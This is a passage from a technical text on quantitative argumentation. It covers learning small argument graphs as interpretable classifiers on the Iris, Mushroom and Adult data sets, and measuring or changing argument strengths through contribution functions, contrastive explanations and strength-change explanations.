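Without meta-arguments, the graph would need 1,023 edges, one from every non-empty set of switches. Each edge's weight must equal an alternating sum of the log-odds of *light* over every setting in which all switches outside that edge's set are down. For two switches, the sum is the log-odds with both up, minus the log-odds with each one up alone, plus the log-odds with neither up. Because the light changes with every switch, all the terms in each sum have the same sign, so no weight can be zero and no edge can be left out. Joint edges therefore keep a graph small when a few particular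 combinations matter, as with heat and rain, but meta-arguments keep it far smaller when the verdict depends on how many features hold.

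## Flowers, mushrooms and incomes: learning a small argument graph from data

The graph for the staircase light was easy to draw because we knew the function in advance. In most classification problems nobody does, and an algorithm has to find the graph from examples. Spieler and colleagues made a first attempt in 2021 with a genetic algorithm, and Potyka and colleagues added a second search method, particle swarm optimization, in 2022. Both papers use the same three public data sets:

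- Iris: 150 flowers with four measurements each, to be sorted into three species.
- Mushroom: 8,124 mushrooms with 22 features such as smell and colour, to be sorted into edible and poisonous.
- Adult: census records of 48,842 people, to be sorted by whether they earn more than $50,000 a year.

### Mining rules first and arguing afterwards

Spieler and colleagues were reacting to a 2017 proposal by Matthias Thimm and Kristian Kersting. *Towards Understanding and Arguing with Classifiers* (Shao, Rienstra and colleagues, 2020), which Thimm and Kersting co-wrote, describes the proposal as a two-step method. First, a rule-mining algorithm collects rules that fit enough cases in the data and hold in a large enough share of them. If both thresholds are low, this produces a huge number of rules, many of which conflict. For example, "odourless mushrooms are edible" and "mushrooms with green spores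 are poisonous" contradict each other when an odourless mushroom has green spores. Second, an argumentation system treats the rules as arguments and determines which ones prevail. According to Rago and colleagues, the system was DeLP, a logic programming language for rules with exceptions.

The advantages of this approach are that every argument is a rule a person can read, the explanation shows why the reasons for a label beat the reasons against it, and experts can add their own arguments. Spieler and colleagues object that the two steps are hard to connect, because the mining algorithm selects rules before anyone knows whether they will help with classification, and so often returns too many meaningless ones. Their own method keeps an edge only if the finished classifier performs well with it.

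Other work still mines rules first. *XARF* (2025) finds them with Apriori, a standard algorithm for finding frequent combinations of items, and then builds arguments and attacks from the rules.

### Training the weights and counting the graphs

Once the edges of a graph are fixed, learning its weights and base scores is routine. Under the MLP-based semantics the graph is a neural network, so one can train it by backpropagation. This method compares the output with the correct label, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error.

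Suppose a mushroom is poisonous but the class argument *poisonous* has a strength of only 0.7, which is 0.3 too low. A meta-argument with strength 0.5 supports it with weight 2, and an input with strength 1 supports the meta-argument. With the usual measure of error, the weight of the edge into *poisonous* rises in proportion to 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The weight of the edge from the input rises in proportion to 0.3 × 2 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), which is also 0.15, where the last two factors are the slope of the logistic curve at the meta-argument. At a learning rate of 0.1, both weights rise by 0.015. The weights of edges from inputs with strength 0 don't change, because those inputs had no influence on the result.

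Choosing the edges is harder because each edge is either present or absent, so one cannot change it slightly and calculate the effect. For Iris, the four measurements give 12 input arguments. With 12 meta-arguments and three class arguments, there are 12 × 12 + 12 × 3 = 180 possible edges, and so 2^180, or about 1.5 × 10^54, possible graphs. Many of these differ only in the order of the meta-arguments, but there are only about 479 million such orders, so more than 10^45 different graphs remain. Potyka and colleagues also limit the number of edges leaving each argument, but even a limit of two allows about 8 × 10^32 graphs, counting different orders separately.

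Potyka and colleagues put small size ahead of accuracy, so they search only among small graphs instead of training a dense network and deleting its weak edges. They point out that research on sparse networks usually has the opposite priority and reduces size mainly to save memory and computation.

### The score

Both search methods need a number that says how good a graph is. After training a candidate, they compute

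score = (1 − λ) × accuracy + λ × sparsity,

where accuracy is the share of training cases that the graph classifies correctly, and sparsity is the share of possible edges that it leaves out. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of sparsity.

Spieler and colleagues use λ = 0.1 for Iris. A graph with 8 of the 180 possible edges and an accuracy of 97% then scores 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 172/180 ≈ 0.969, while a fully connected graph that classifies every flower correctly scores 0.9. Each additional edge lowers the score by 0.1/180, or about 0.0006, and each additional percentage point of accuracy raises it by 0.009, so a one-point gain in accuracy offsets about 16 additional edges.

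This exchange rate matters more than λ itself, because the penalty for an edge also depends on how many edges are possible. The details of the swarm experiments are in a bachelor's thesis by Bazo (2021), *Learning Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks Using Sparse Neural Networks and Swarm Intelligence Algorithms*. For Iris, Bazo allows six meta-arguments, which makes 90 possible edges, and gives sparsity a weight of 0.3. A point of accuracy is then worth only about two edges. The two methods therefore weighted accuracy and sparsity differently, and one would expect the swarm to find smaller and less accurate graphs even if both searched equally well.

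The score can also favor a graph with no edges over an accurate one. About 75% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less. The genetic algorithm uses λ = 0.4 for this data set, so a graph with no edges that always predicts the lower income scores 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 = 0.85. A fully connected graph that makes no mistakes scores 0.6.

### The genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm keeps a collection of candidate solutions, called a population, and repeatedly combines the better ones. Spieler and colleagues write each graph as a string of zeros and ones, with one digit per possible edge. For Iris the algorithm works as follows:

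1. Create 20 random graphs, each with 12 edges from inputs to meta-arguments and 6 from meta-arguments to classes.
2. Train every graph by backpropagation and compute its score.
3. Pick three graphs at random and select the best of them as a parent. Repeat this until there are enough parents.
4. Take pairs of parents and, with probability 0.9, swap the stretch of digits between two random points.
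5. Flip each digit of the new strings with probability 0.001.
6. Copy the best 10% of the old population unchanged, fill the remaining places with the new graphs, and return to step 2.

The search ends after 20 rounds, or earlier if the score does not improve for five rounds. It therefore trains at most 400 graphs for Iris and at most 2,000 for each of the other two data sets, where the population is 100.

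At a flip probability of 0.001, a string of 180 digits has 0.18 mutations on average, so about five in six new Iris graphs have none. The search mostly recombines edges from the random starting graphs, and about a sixth of the possible edges from inputs to meta-arguments appear in none of those graphs.

Recombination also has a weakness on graphs, because meta-arguments are interchangeable. Two parents may have the same useful combination of inputs, one in its first meta-argument and the other in its seventh. Swapping a stretch of digits can then give a child two copies of that combination, or none. Spieler and colleagues describe their operators as general-purpose and suggest replacing them with ones designed for this kind of graph.

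### Particle swarm optimization

Particle swarm optimization imitates how flocks of birds move together. Each particle is a graph that changes at every step. It records the best graph it has been so far, and all particles share a record of the best graph that any of them has found. For every possible edge, a particle also has a velocity v, which determines how likely the edge is to be present at the next step.

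Let x be 1 if the edge is in the particle's current graph and 0 if not. Let p and g be the same for the particle's own best graph and for the best graph overall. The velocity changes to

v′ = w·v + c₁·r₁·(p − x) + c₂·r₂·(g − x),

where r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The constant w determines how much of the old velocity remains, and c₁ and c₂ determine how strongly the two best graphs attract the particle. In the standard version, the edge is then present with probability φ(v′), where φ is again the logistic function.

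In the standard version, an edge that is missing from all three graphs has velocity 0. Since φ(0) is 0.5, it has an even chance of appearing at the next step. Bazo found that graphs that started with few edges had about half of all possible edges one step later. To prevent this, Bazo subtracted a constant from the probability, 0.4 for Iris and 0.5 for the other two data sets, and also limited the number of edges on those two.

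With a constant of 0.5, an edge with velocity 0 never appears. In the first phase for Mushroom, w is 0.9 and c₁ and c₂ are both 2. Suppose an edge with velocity 0 is missing from the current graph but belongs to both best graphs. If both random numbers are 0.5, its new velocity is 2 and it appears with probability 0.88 − 0.5 = 0.38. Later phases strengthen the attraction to the best graph overall, so the particles explore first and refine later.

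This correction has two side effects that Bazo doesn't discuss. First, an edge that no particle starts with can never enter the search, because only the best graphs can give it a positive velocity. Second, the probability that an edge is present never exceeds 0.5, even if it has proved useful for every particle. The chance that six particular edges are all present at the same step is therefore below 1 in 64, so the search favours very small graphs before it computes the score.

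On Mushroom, this bias helped. With the correction and the edge limits, ten runs gave graphs with 6.4 edges on average and a test accuracy of 97.6%. Without them, the graphs had 71 edges and an accuracy of 99.0%. The small graphs do better on the score that the search was meant to maximise, at about 0.98 compared with 0.96, so the unrestricted swarm had failed to find them.

### Accuracy and size

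Potyka and colleagues report averages over ten runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. In each run, a fifth of the data serves as the test set.

| Data set | Method | Test accuracy (%) | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Decision tree | 95 (3.73) | depth 2 to 5 |
| Iris | Genetic algorithm | 97.34 (about 2) | 8.2 edges (1.72) |
| Iris | Particle swarm | 94.33 (3) | 6.4 edges (2.1) |
| Mushroom | Decision tree | 99.98 (0.05) | depth 7 |
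| Mushroom | Genetic algorithm | 97.12 (1.63) | 16.5 edges (5.02) |
| Mushroom | Particle swarm | 97.61 (0.59) | 6.4 edges (1.27) |
| Adult | Decision tree | 82.44 (0.23) | depth 2 |
| Adult | Genetic algorithm | 81.72 (0.29) | 13.6 edges (4.22) |
| Adult | Particle swarm | 81.29 (0.7) | 9.1 edges (2.82) |

The depth of a tree is the largest number of questions it asks about any one case.

The differences on Iris mean little, because a test set has only 30 flowers and each flower counts for 3.3 percentage points. Over ten runs, the genetic algorithm's graphs made 8 mistakes in 300 classifications, the trees made 15 and the swarm's graphs made 17. The ten test sets also overlap, because they come from the same 150 flowers. The swarm's graphs classified only 89% of their training flowers correctly, so their 94% on the test flowers probably includes some luck.

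The trees are clearly more accurate than the swarm's graphs on Mushroom. Of about 1,625 mushrooms in a test set, the graphs misclassify about 39 and the trees less than one.

On Adult, always predicting the lower income would be right about 75% of the time. The graphs are six or seven percentage points more accurate, which removes about a quarter of the mistakes. For the swarm's graphs, Bazo reports an average recall (also called balanced accuracy) of 0.69. Together with the overall accuracy, this implies that they correctly classify about 94% of the people with lower incomes but only about 44% of those above $50,000. Bazo names class imbalance as the most significant issue left open for this data set.

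The table lists a tree of depth 2 as the best baseline for Adult, which flatters the graphs. Spieler and colleagues had already found that deep trees do significantly better on Adult and Mushroom. Bazo measured trees of every depth, which gives a fuller comparison:

| Model | Iris (%) | Mushroom (%) | Adult (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of depth 1 | 64.3 | 88.5 | 75.3 |
| Tree of depth 2 | 93.3 | 95.3 | 80.0 |
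| Swarm's graphs | 94.3 | 97.6 | 81.3 |
| Tree of depth 3 | 95.3 | 98.5 | 81.6 |
| Tree of depth 4 | 94.3 | 99.2 | 83.0 |
| Tree of depth 7 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 85.1 |
| Dense network | 98.0 | 99.9 | 84.1 |

On all three data sets, the swarm's graphs fall between trees of depth 2 and depth 3 in accuracy. A tree of depth 3 contains at most seven questions, and the graphs have six to nine edges on average, so the two are about the same size at equal accuracy. This supports the claim in both papers that graphs perform like shallow trees, but it gives no reason to prefer a graph for its accuracy or size. Learning a tree also takes far less time than training the hundreds or thousands of small networks that the swarm needs to find a graph.

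The swarm's graphs lose accuracy by being small. The dense networks, which have the same inputs, are two to four points more accurate.

### The mushroom graph, path by path

Potyka and colleagues print one learnt graph for each data set. The Mushroom graph has three inputs, two meta-arguments, five edges and one class argument, *poisonous*. Readers can follow it backwards from the class.

The first meta-argument supports *poisonous*, and two inputs attack it, *no smell* and *smells of anise*. If neither input holds, the meta-argument keeps its base score and raises the strength of *poisonous*. If one holds, it divides the meta-argument's odds by about 30 or more, which removes most of the support.

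The second meta-argument attacks *poisonous*. The input *smells of almond* supports it, so a smell of almond counts against the mushroom being poisonous.

The whole graph therefore reduces to one rule: a mushroom is poisonous unless it smells of almond or anise or has no smell. This rule is right for 98.33% of the test mushrooms. Over the full data set of 8,124 mushrooms, it gets about 120 wrong, all of them odourless and poisonous. These are the mistakes that matter to someone who picks mushrooms, but the score counts them the same as edible mushrooms labelled poisonous. The graph is at least simple enough for a reader to notice that it labels every odourless mushroom edible.

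The graph is also more complicated than it needs to be. Potyka and colleagues write that the first meta-argument is necessary to capture the joint effect of its two attackers. But each mushroom in the data has only one smell, so the two attackers never hold together and have no joint effect. One can give *poisonous* a base score of 0.88 and let the three smells attack it directly with weight −4. Its strength is then 0.12 for those smells and 0.88 for all others, which gives the same verdicts with three edges and no meta-arguments. (They do suggest a similar simplification for the path from almond.)

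The simplified graph is a logistic regression, but Spieler and colleagues report that their graphs did better than logistic regression on this data set. A logistic regression given the same yes-or-no inputs can represent the rule about smells exactly, so theirs probably received the features in a different form or was not trained well. They do not describe how they prepared the data for the logistic regression.

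The Adult graph has only four inputs and six edges, but it is harder to read because all the edges are attacks. The inputs are a bachelor's degree, being married, an executive or managerial job, and a job in a professional speciality. Every path from an input to *income above $50,000* consists of two attacks, so each input counts in favour of a high income. These effects are plausible, but the reader has to infer them from a graph that shows only attacks. Bazo proposes changing the score to discourage such double attacks.

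The edge weights Bazo gives for the printed graphs range from about 1.8 to 4.7 in magnitude, so they all exceed the cap of 1. The drawback of the cap, which is severe for the staircase light, therefore did not arise in these three examples.

### How typical the printed graphs are

Potyka and colleagues say that they picked the three graphs by hand. All three are smaller than average. The Mushroom graph has 5 edges, compared with an average of 6.4 for the swarm and 16.5 for the genetic algorithm, and the Adult graph has 6, compared with 9.1 and 13.6. These two graphs are also more accurate than average. They attribute this to sparser models being less likely to overfit, that is, to learn accidental features of the training data. But the swarm's graphs show no sign of overfitting on these data sets, since their average accuracy is almost the same on training and test data, at 97.7% and 97.6%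 for Mushroom and 81.0% and 81.3% for Adult. Selection is a simpler explanation, because there is usually a good graph among ten.

The claims about readability are the researchers' own judgements, as neither paper tested readability on people. Potyka and colleagues "feel" that graphs with one middle layer can be easier to interpret than deeper trees. Spieler and colleagues reason that each class appears only once in a graph, whereas a tree can reach the same class by many routes. Their Mushroom tree of depth 4, for example, has five endpoints for "poisonous" and four for "edible". The graph therefore helps a reader who wants to know everything that counts for or against a class. If the reader wants to know why one particular mushroom got its label, the tree may be easier, because the reader has to follow at most four answers and do no arithmetic.

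An edge in such a graph can be easy to read and still carry the wrong label, as seems to have happened in the 2021 paper. Spieler and colleagues explain one of their Iris graphs by saying that a sepal length below 3.0 centimetres supports the species setosa, but the shortest sepal in the data is 4.3 centimetres. They probably meant petal length. Dividing its range into three equal parts puts the first boundary at 2.97 centimetres, and all setosa flowers fall below it.

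### Three versions of the classifier's confidence

A classifier often has to report its confidence as well as its chosen label. When the graph has several class arguments, their strengths must be converted into shares that add up to 1. The sources describe three ways to do this.

Both papers define the conversion as a softmax, which raises e to the power of each strength and divides by the total. Because strengths lie between 0 and 1, this severely limits the confidence. With two classes, confidence is highest when the strengths are 1 and 0, which gives e / (e + 1) ≈ 0.73. With three classes, such as the three species of iris, the maximum confidence is e / (e + 2) ≈ 0.58, even when the graph fully accepts one species and fully rejects the other two.

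In explaining the Iris graph, Potyka and colleagues still call the conversion a softmax, but their printed formula simply divides each strength by the sum of the strengths. In the thesis, Bazo uses softmax as the activation function of the class layer, and so applies it to the log-odds of the class arguments instead of their strengths.

| Conversion | Confidence for strengths 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05 |
|---|---|
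| Softmax of the strengths | 0.53 |
| Plain ratio | 0.86 |
| Softmax of the log-odds | 0.98 |

All three conversions choose the same label, so the accuracies in the tables do not depend on which one is used. The choice does affect the confidence, and it affects training because the usual measure of error penalises low confidence in the correct label. With a softmax of the strengths, the error on Iris could never fall below 0.55 per flower, even for a perfect classifier, and training would keep increasing the weights to no purpose.

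Any of these conversions also makes the classes compete, since a stronger *virginica* lowers the shares of *versicolor* and *setosa*. Potyka and colleagues consider representing this competition as attacks between the class arguments. The issue does not arise for the Mushroom and Adult graphs because each has a single class argument, whose strength can serve as the confidence.

### Bins and fuzzy arguments

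A decision tree chooses its cut-off points while it learns, but an argument graph receives inputs that are already binned, so poorly chosen bins limit what it can learn. Bazo divides petal length into four bins with equal numbers of flowers, with boundaries at 1.6, 4.35 and 5.1 centimetres. Setosa petals are at most 1.9 centimetres long and those of the other two species are at least 3.0, so any boundary between these values would separate setosa perfectly. The bin from 1.6 to 4.35 mixes the longer setosa petals with the shorter versicolor ones. Other inputs can compensate for this, and the dense network reached 98% with the same bins, but compensating requires extra edges.

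Both papers suggest softening hard boundaries with the fuzzy input arguments mentioned earlier. In the Iris graph, the input "petal length between 5.1 and 6.9" would become "petal length about 6", with a strength of 1 only at the centre of the interval. The MLP-based semantics already allows this, because an input can have any base score from 0 to 1.

If the strength falls in a straight line to 0 at 5.1 and 6.9, a flower with petals of 5.9 centimetres gets 0.89 and one with 5.2 gets 0.11. A flower at exactly 5.1 gets 0, and if the neighbouring argument also falls to 0 at its own boundary, the graph contains no information about this flower's petals. The intervals therefore have to overlap. For example, each argument can fall to 0 at the centre of the neighbouring bin, which is about 4.7 for the bin from 4.35 to 5.1. The flower at 5.1 then counts as "about 4.7" to degree 0.7 and as "about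 6" to degree 0.3.

Fuzzy arguments would make the classifier less sensitive to tiny differences in measurement, and training could adjust the centres and widths of the intervals along with the weights. But they would make individual decisions harder to follow. Each input in the mushroom graph is either true or false, whereas a reader of a fuzzy graph would have to track several intermediate strengths through the middle layer. The two papers suggest both fuzzy arguments and joint edges but test neither.

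### Later graphs and other readable models

Rago and colleagues describe learnt classifiers that explain themselves faithfully as an especially exciting prospect. They also observe that research combining argumentation with machine learning mostly uses small, basic data sets, often from the public collection that includes Iris, Mushroom and Adult. Later work has mostly used other methods to produce a small graph.

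Dondio's *Towards Argumentative Decision Graphs* (2021) tackled a similar problem at the same time, with arguments that are accepted or rejected outright. Some arguments predict the label, and others only interact with those that do. Rizzo and Longo avoid the search over graphs by starting from a decision tree. Their balanced accuracy of 0.73 on census incomes is slightly higher than the 0.69 achieved by the swarm's graphs, though they may have prepared the data differently.

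Other methods build the graph from past cases, and some of these learn it by gradient descent. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2026) found in *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* that such a method was comparable to decision trees on some tasks, although it may need a fallback for cases that the arguments do not settle.

Readable models from outside argumentation are harder to beat. The two founding papers compare their graphs with only two kinds, decision trees and logistic regression. A rule list, a series of "if … then … else" statements, could express the mushroom graph in a single line. The 2019 journal version of Rudin's paper includes a list with three conditions that predicts re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, and the algorithm that produced it can prove that no other list of its kind scores higher. Neither the genetic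 algorithm nor the swarm can prove this for its graphs. Additive models, which add up a separate effect for each feature, would be another natural comparison for Adult, where all four inputs in the printed graph count in the same direction. An argument graph with a middle layer should have an advantage over additive models when the effect of one feature depends on another, as with the staircase light. None of the three printed graphs clearly shows such a case, so data sets with known interactions would better test what the middle layer adds.

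## Two attackers, one verdict: explaining and changing an argument's strength

Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5 and two attackers, each of strength 1. Under DF-QuAD its strength is 0.5 × (1 − 1) × (1 − 1) = 0. Even this small graph does not show how much each attacker contributed. Removing one attacker leaves the claim's strength at 0, because the other alone reduces it to 0. By this test neither attacker made any difference, although together they lowered the claim's strength from 0.5 to 0.

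### Four measures of contribution

A contribution function assigns a number to the effect of one argument on the strength of another, the topic argument. Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, compare four such functions on acyclic graphs:

- Removal: the topic argument's strength minus the strength it would have without the contributor.
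- Intrinsic removal: the same difference, but after deleting all edges into the contributor, so that it gets no credit for help from its own supporters.
- Gradient: the rate at which the topic argument's strength changes when the contributor's base score changes slightly.
- Shapley value: the average effect of adding the contributor, over all orders in which one could add the arguments to the graph. It comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among players.

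If the attackers have strengths b and c, the claim's strength is 0.5(1 − b)(1 − c). Its slope with respect to b is −0.5(1 − c), which is 0 when c is 1, so the gradient is as unhelpful here as removal. The Shapley value averages each attacker's effect over the two orders in which the attackers can be added. The first attacker added lowers the claim's strength from 0.5 to 0, and the second has no further effect. Each attacker therefore gets the average of −0.5 and 0, which is −0.25.

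Kampik and colleagues evaluate this graph under several semantics. The table adds the MLP-based semantics and lists the contribution of each attacker.

| Semantics | Strength of the claim | Total change | Removal | Gradient | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Euler-based | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
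| MLP-based | 0.12 | −0.38 | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.19 |

Of these four semantics, only DF-QuAD gives removal contributions and gradients of 0. But under the other three, the removal contributions still add up to less than the total change. Under quadratic energy, for example, they account for 0.30 of a drop of 0.40.

Under the MLP-based semantics, this gap disappears on the log-odds scale. Each attacker subtracts 1 from the claim's log-odds whether or not the other is present, so both the removal method and the Shapley value assign it −1, and the two contributions add up to the total, −2. This works for direct attackers and supporters that do not affect one another. An input that acts through a meta-argument passes through a second logistic curve, so its effect depends on the other inputs.

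The measures also differ when arguments form a chain. In another example from Kampik and colleagues, one argument attacks the claim and another supports the attacker. All three base scores are 0.5, and DF-QuAD gives the claim a final strength of 0.125.

| Contributor | Removal | Intrinsic removal | Gradient | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | −0.375 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.3125 |
| Supporter of the attacker | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.25 | −0.0625 |

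The removal method attributes the whole drop of 0.375 to the attacker, including the part that depends on its supporter, and then counts that part again for the supporter. The Shapley values split the drop without counting any part twice.

### Principles that no single measure satisfies

Kampik and colleagues state formal principles for contribution functions, as others have done for semantics. In the table below, the first three principles separate the main measures, while all of the measures satisfy the fourth:

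| Principle | Removal | Gradient | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative contribution existence: contributions add up to the total change | no | no | yes |
| Quantitative counterfactuality: a contribution equals the effect of removal | yes | no | no |
| Quantitative local faithfulness: a contribution gives the effect of a small change in base score | no | yes | no |
| Directionality: an argument with no path to the topic argument contributes 0 | yes | yes | yes |

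Intrinsic removal satisfies only directionality.

These principles can conflict even about the sign of a contribution. Suppose an argument e supports one supporter and two attackers of a claim. The claim has base score 0.5, and those three arguments have base score 0, so each has the same strength t as e. Under DF-QuAD, the claim's strength is 0.5(1 − t(1 − t)), which falls until t reaches 0.5 and then rises again. At t = 0.6 it is 0.38. Removing e would raise it to 0.5, so the removal contribution is −0.12, but the gradient is +0.1. Both are correct, but the removal contribution is useful for deciding whether e should be in the debate at all, and the gradient is useful when e's exact base score is uncertain.

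The Shapley value can also have the opposite sign to the effect measured by removal. In one DF-QuAD graph, an argument has a Shapley value of +0.002, although the topic argument would be 0.011 stronger without it. But the Shapley value works better than removal or the gradient when there are many similar arguments. If a claim with base score 0.5 has ten supporters of strength 1 under quadratic energy, its strength rises to 0.995. Removing any one supporter lowers this by only about 0.001, and the gradient is equally small, so a reader might conclude that the supporters hardly matter. The Shapley value is about 0.05 for each supporter.

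Kampik and colleagues also state that, under quadratic energy, at least one argument has a non-zero removal contribution whenever the topic argument's strength differs from its base score. This needs an exception for base scores of 0. Suppose a claim with base score 0.5 has a main attacker of strength 1 and two reserve attackers with base score 0. A helper of strength 1 supports both reserves, but the main attacker also attacks both, so they stay at 0. The claim ends at 0.25. Removing the main attacker raises each reserve to 0.5, which leaves the claim at 0.25. Removing the helper or a reserve doesn't change the claim's strength. All removal contributions are therefore 0, even though the claim has lost half its strength.

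In practice the measures often agree on the main points. Kampik and colleagues apply them to a graph that explains a film's score on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. All four give the writing a negative contribution and everything else a positive one, with acting contributing the most. But in absolute terms, the writing has both the smallest removal contribution (−0.004) and the largest gradient (−0.21). An explanation that lists only the most important arguments could therefore put the writing first or leave it out, depending on the measure.

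### The cost of assigning responsibility

Removing arguments to measure their contributions takes one extra evaluation of the graph per contributor. A single backward pass, as in training a neural network, gives the gradients for all arguments. Exact Shapley values take much more computation because they require the topic argument's strength in every subgraph, and n other arguments form 2ⁿ subgraphs.

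This is no obstacle for the small mushroom graph described earlier, because five other arguments give only 32 subgraphs. An Iris graph in which all 12 inputs and 12 meta-arguments affect a class would have about 16.8 million.

Averaging over randomly chosen orders instead of all of them reduces the computation, and is a standard technique outside argumentation. Adding an argument changes a strength by at most 1, so 10,000 random orders give a standard error of at most 0.01. For the Iris graph this takes about 240,000 evaluations. Another option is to score groups of arguments, using the definitions in *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (2025). Grouping the three bins of each measurement would turn the 24 arguments into 16 units with 65,536 combinations. The scores would show how much petal length mattered, but not which of its bins mattered.

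### Why this label and not that one

People who ask why a classifier chose a label often have an alternative in mind. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* therefore explains the difference between the strengths of two topic arguments. In its introductory example, *stripes* and *herbivore* both support *zebra*, but only *herbivore* also supports *horse*, so *stripes* is the reason for choosing *zebra* over *horse*.

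The method subtracts an argument's contribution to one topic argument from its contribution to the other. The paper proves that subtraction is the only way to combine the two contributions that meets three conditions. Swapping the two topic arguments must reverse the sign of the result. If an argument affects only the first topic argument, the result must equal its contribution to that topic argument. For any topic arguments A, B and C, the result for A over C must equal the result for A over B plus the result for B over C.

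The paper tests this on data about COMPAS, a tool that rates the risk of reoffending. The researchers first planted a racial bias by relabelling 70% of the African-American defendants in the low-risk category as medium risk, and about 70% of those in the medium category as high risk. They then trained a network with 16 hidden units and translated it into an argument graph.

For one African-American defendant, the network predicted medium risk, but it predicted low risk when the researchers changed only the defendant's race. The gradient of *medium* with respect to race was −0.02, the smallest of the eight features in absolute value. The gradient of *medium* over *low* was 0.28, the largest of the eight. This is probably because the planted bias moves people both from low to medium and from medium to high, so its effects on *medium* partly cancel. Across 141 such defendants, race had an average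 rank of 5.16 among the eight features for *medium* alone and 2.62 for *medium* over *low*.

The researchers selected these 141 defendants because changing their race changed the prediction. The test therefore shows that the contrast can reveal a known bias more clearly, but not how often race would rank high in a classifier without such a bias.

*Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) compares a graph before and after an update to explain why the update has reversed which of two arguments is stronger. Suppose the update adds both attackers, and the claim's strength falls from 0.5 to 0, below a rival claim at 0.3. Either attacker is a sufficient explanation because it could have caused the reversal alone. Only the two together form a counterfactual explanation, since undoing the reversal requires removing both. They also form a necessary explanation, because the reversal could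 not have happened without at least one of them. These sets describe the situation better than any single number per attacker, but finding them requires searching through subsets of the changed arguments.

### Which base scores would change the verdict

Someone who disagrees with a verdict may want to know what would change it. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* starts from a desired order of strengths, such as *accept the application* above *reject the application*, and a list of arguments whose base scores may change. It defines a strength change explanation as a set of new base scores for some of these arguments that produces the desired order. The best explanation has the smallest sum of changes.

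Suppose the claim with two attackers has to overtake a rival at 0.2, and only the attackers' base scores may change. Under DF-QuAD, lowering just one attacker's base score has no effect, even to 0. The smallest total change that works is about 1.26, which lowers both attackers' base scores to just under 0.37.

The definition covers two earlier problems. The inverse problem is to find base scores that put all arguments of a graph in a given order. The counterfactual problem, which Yin, Potyka and Toni introduced in 2024, is to find base scores that give one argument an exact target strength. One can express this as a problem about order by adding an isolated argument whose base score is the target and requiring the two arguments to be equally strong.

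In some cases one can tell in advance whether an explanation exists. There is none if two arguments are in the wrong order and no path leads to either from an argument whose base score can be changed. There is also none if the task is to reverse the order of two arguments that have the same attackers and supporters and whose own base scores are fixed. An explanation always exists if the arguments to be ordered have no attackers or supporters and their base scores can be changed.

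For other cases the paper uses gradient descent. The program adds up the amounts by which pairs of arguments violate the desired order. It changes each base score slightly to measure the effect on this total, then moves all the scores in the direction that reduces it, for at most 100 rounds. In the example with two attackers, this search would never leave its starting point, because a small change to either attacker has no effect. The search also stops at the first solution it finds, so the change may not be the smallest possible.

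The search was tested under DF-QuAD on 100 random layered graphs for each structure, with every argument connected to all arguments in the next layer. The goal was to put the arguments of the last layer in a given order. The table shows how often this succeeded, depending on which base scores the program could change.

| Arguments per layer | First layer only | Middle layers only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
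| 8, 32, 16, 3 | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| 8, 32, 16, 8 | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| 8, 64, 16, 8, 3 | 3% | 87% | 100% |
| 8, 64, 16, 8, 8 | 0% | 24% | 99% |

The results in the last column are less impressive than they look, because if all base scores may change, one can always set those in the earlier layers to 0 and give the last layer base scores in the desired order. The search also succeeded every time on a second set of graphs, which the researchers had built to guarantee a solution.

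The first column matters most for a classifier because a classifier's first layer contains the facts about a case, and these are the only base scores a loan applicant could hope to change. The failures in that column may have little to do with the search method. An argument in the third layer has at least 32 attackers and supporters, about half of each, with random strengths. Under DF-QuAD, both sides are almost saturated and cancel out, so the argument stays very close to its base score whatever happens in the first layer. But saturation cannot be the whole explanation, because the researchers report broadly similar results for the Euler-based and quadratic energy semantics.

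Sparse classifiers should be easier. The mushroom graph has three yes-or-no inputs, so a program can try all eight combinations. This is also better than using gradient descent, which could produce impossible inputs, such as a base score of 0.4 for *no smell* or two accepted bins of the same feature.

### A formula for the base scores

If the desired strengths of all arguments are known, the MLP-based semantics makes it easy to find suitable base scores. One only has to solve its formula for the base score. For an argument with desired strength s, this gives

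β = φ( ln(s / (1 − s)) − aggregate ),

where the aggregate uses the desired strengths of the attackers and supporters. Each argument needs one calculation, and there is always exactly one answer if the desired strengths lie strictly between 0 and 1.

In the debate about AI and jobs, the claim has an aggregate of −0.6 and a strength of 0.35. To raise its strength to 0.6, it would need a base score of φ(0.41 + 0.6) ≈ 0.73. Under this semantics, there is always a base score that gives the desired strength, but this is not true of some others. A claim with two attackers of strength 1 cannot rise above 0.2 under quadratic energy, even with a base score of 1, and under DF-QuAD it stays at 0.

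The formula also works for graphs with cycles, where it makes the desired strengths a fixed point, but repeated updates may not reach that point. For the oscillating graph of six arguments, if the desired strengths are 0.474 for blue and 0.425 for green, the formula returns the original base scores of 0.5 and 0.4, and updates that start from these scores never settle.

A new base score for the claim itself is a weak explanation, because it means only that the verdict would have been different if the system had favoured the claim more from the start. A useful explanation has to keep that base score fixed and find changes elsewhere, so the search is needed again.

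### Changing the weights of edges

*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) changes edge weights instead. It treats a base score as the prior belief in an argument and an edge weight as its relevance to the discussion. In its film recommendation example, a user who does not care about acting could reduce the weight of the edge from the acting argument without disputing that the acting was good.

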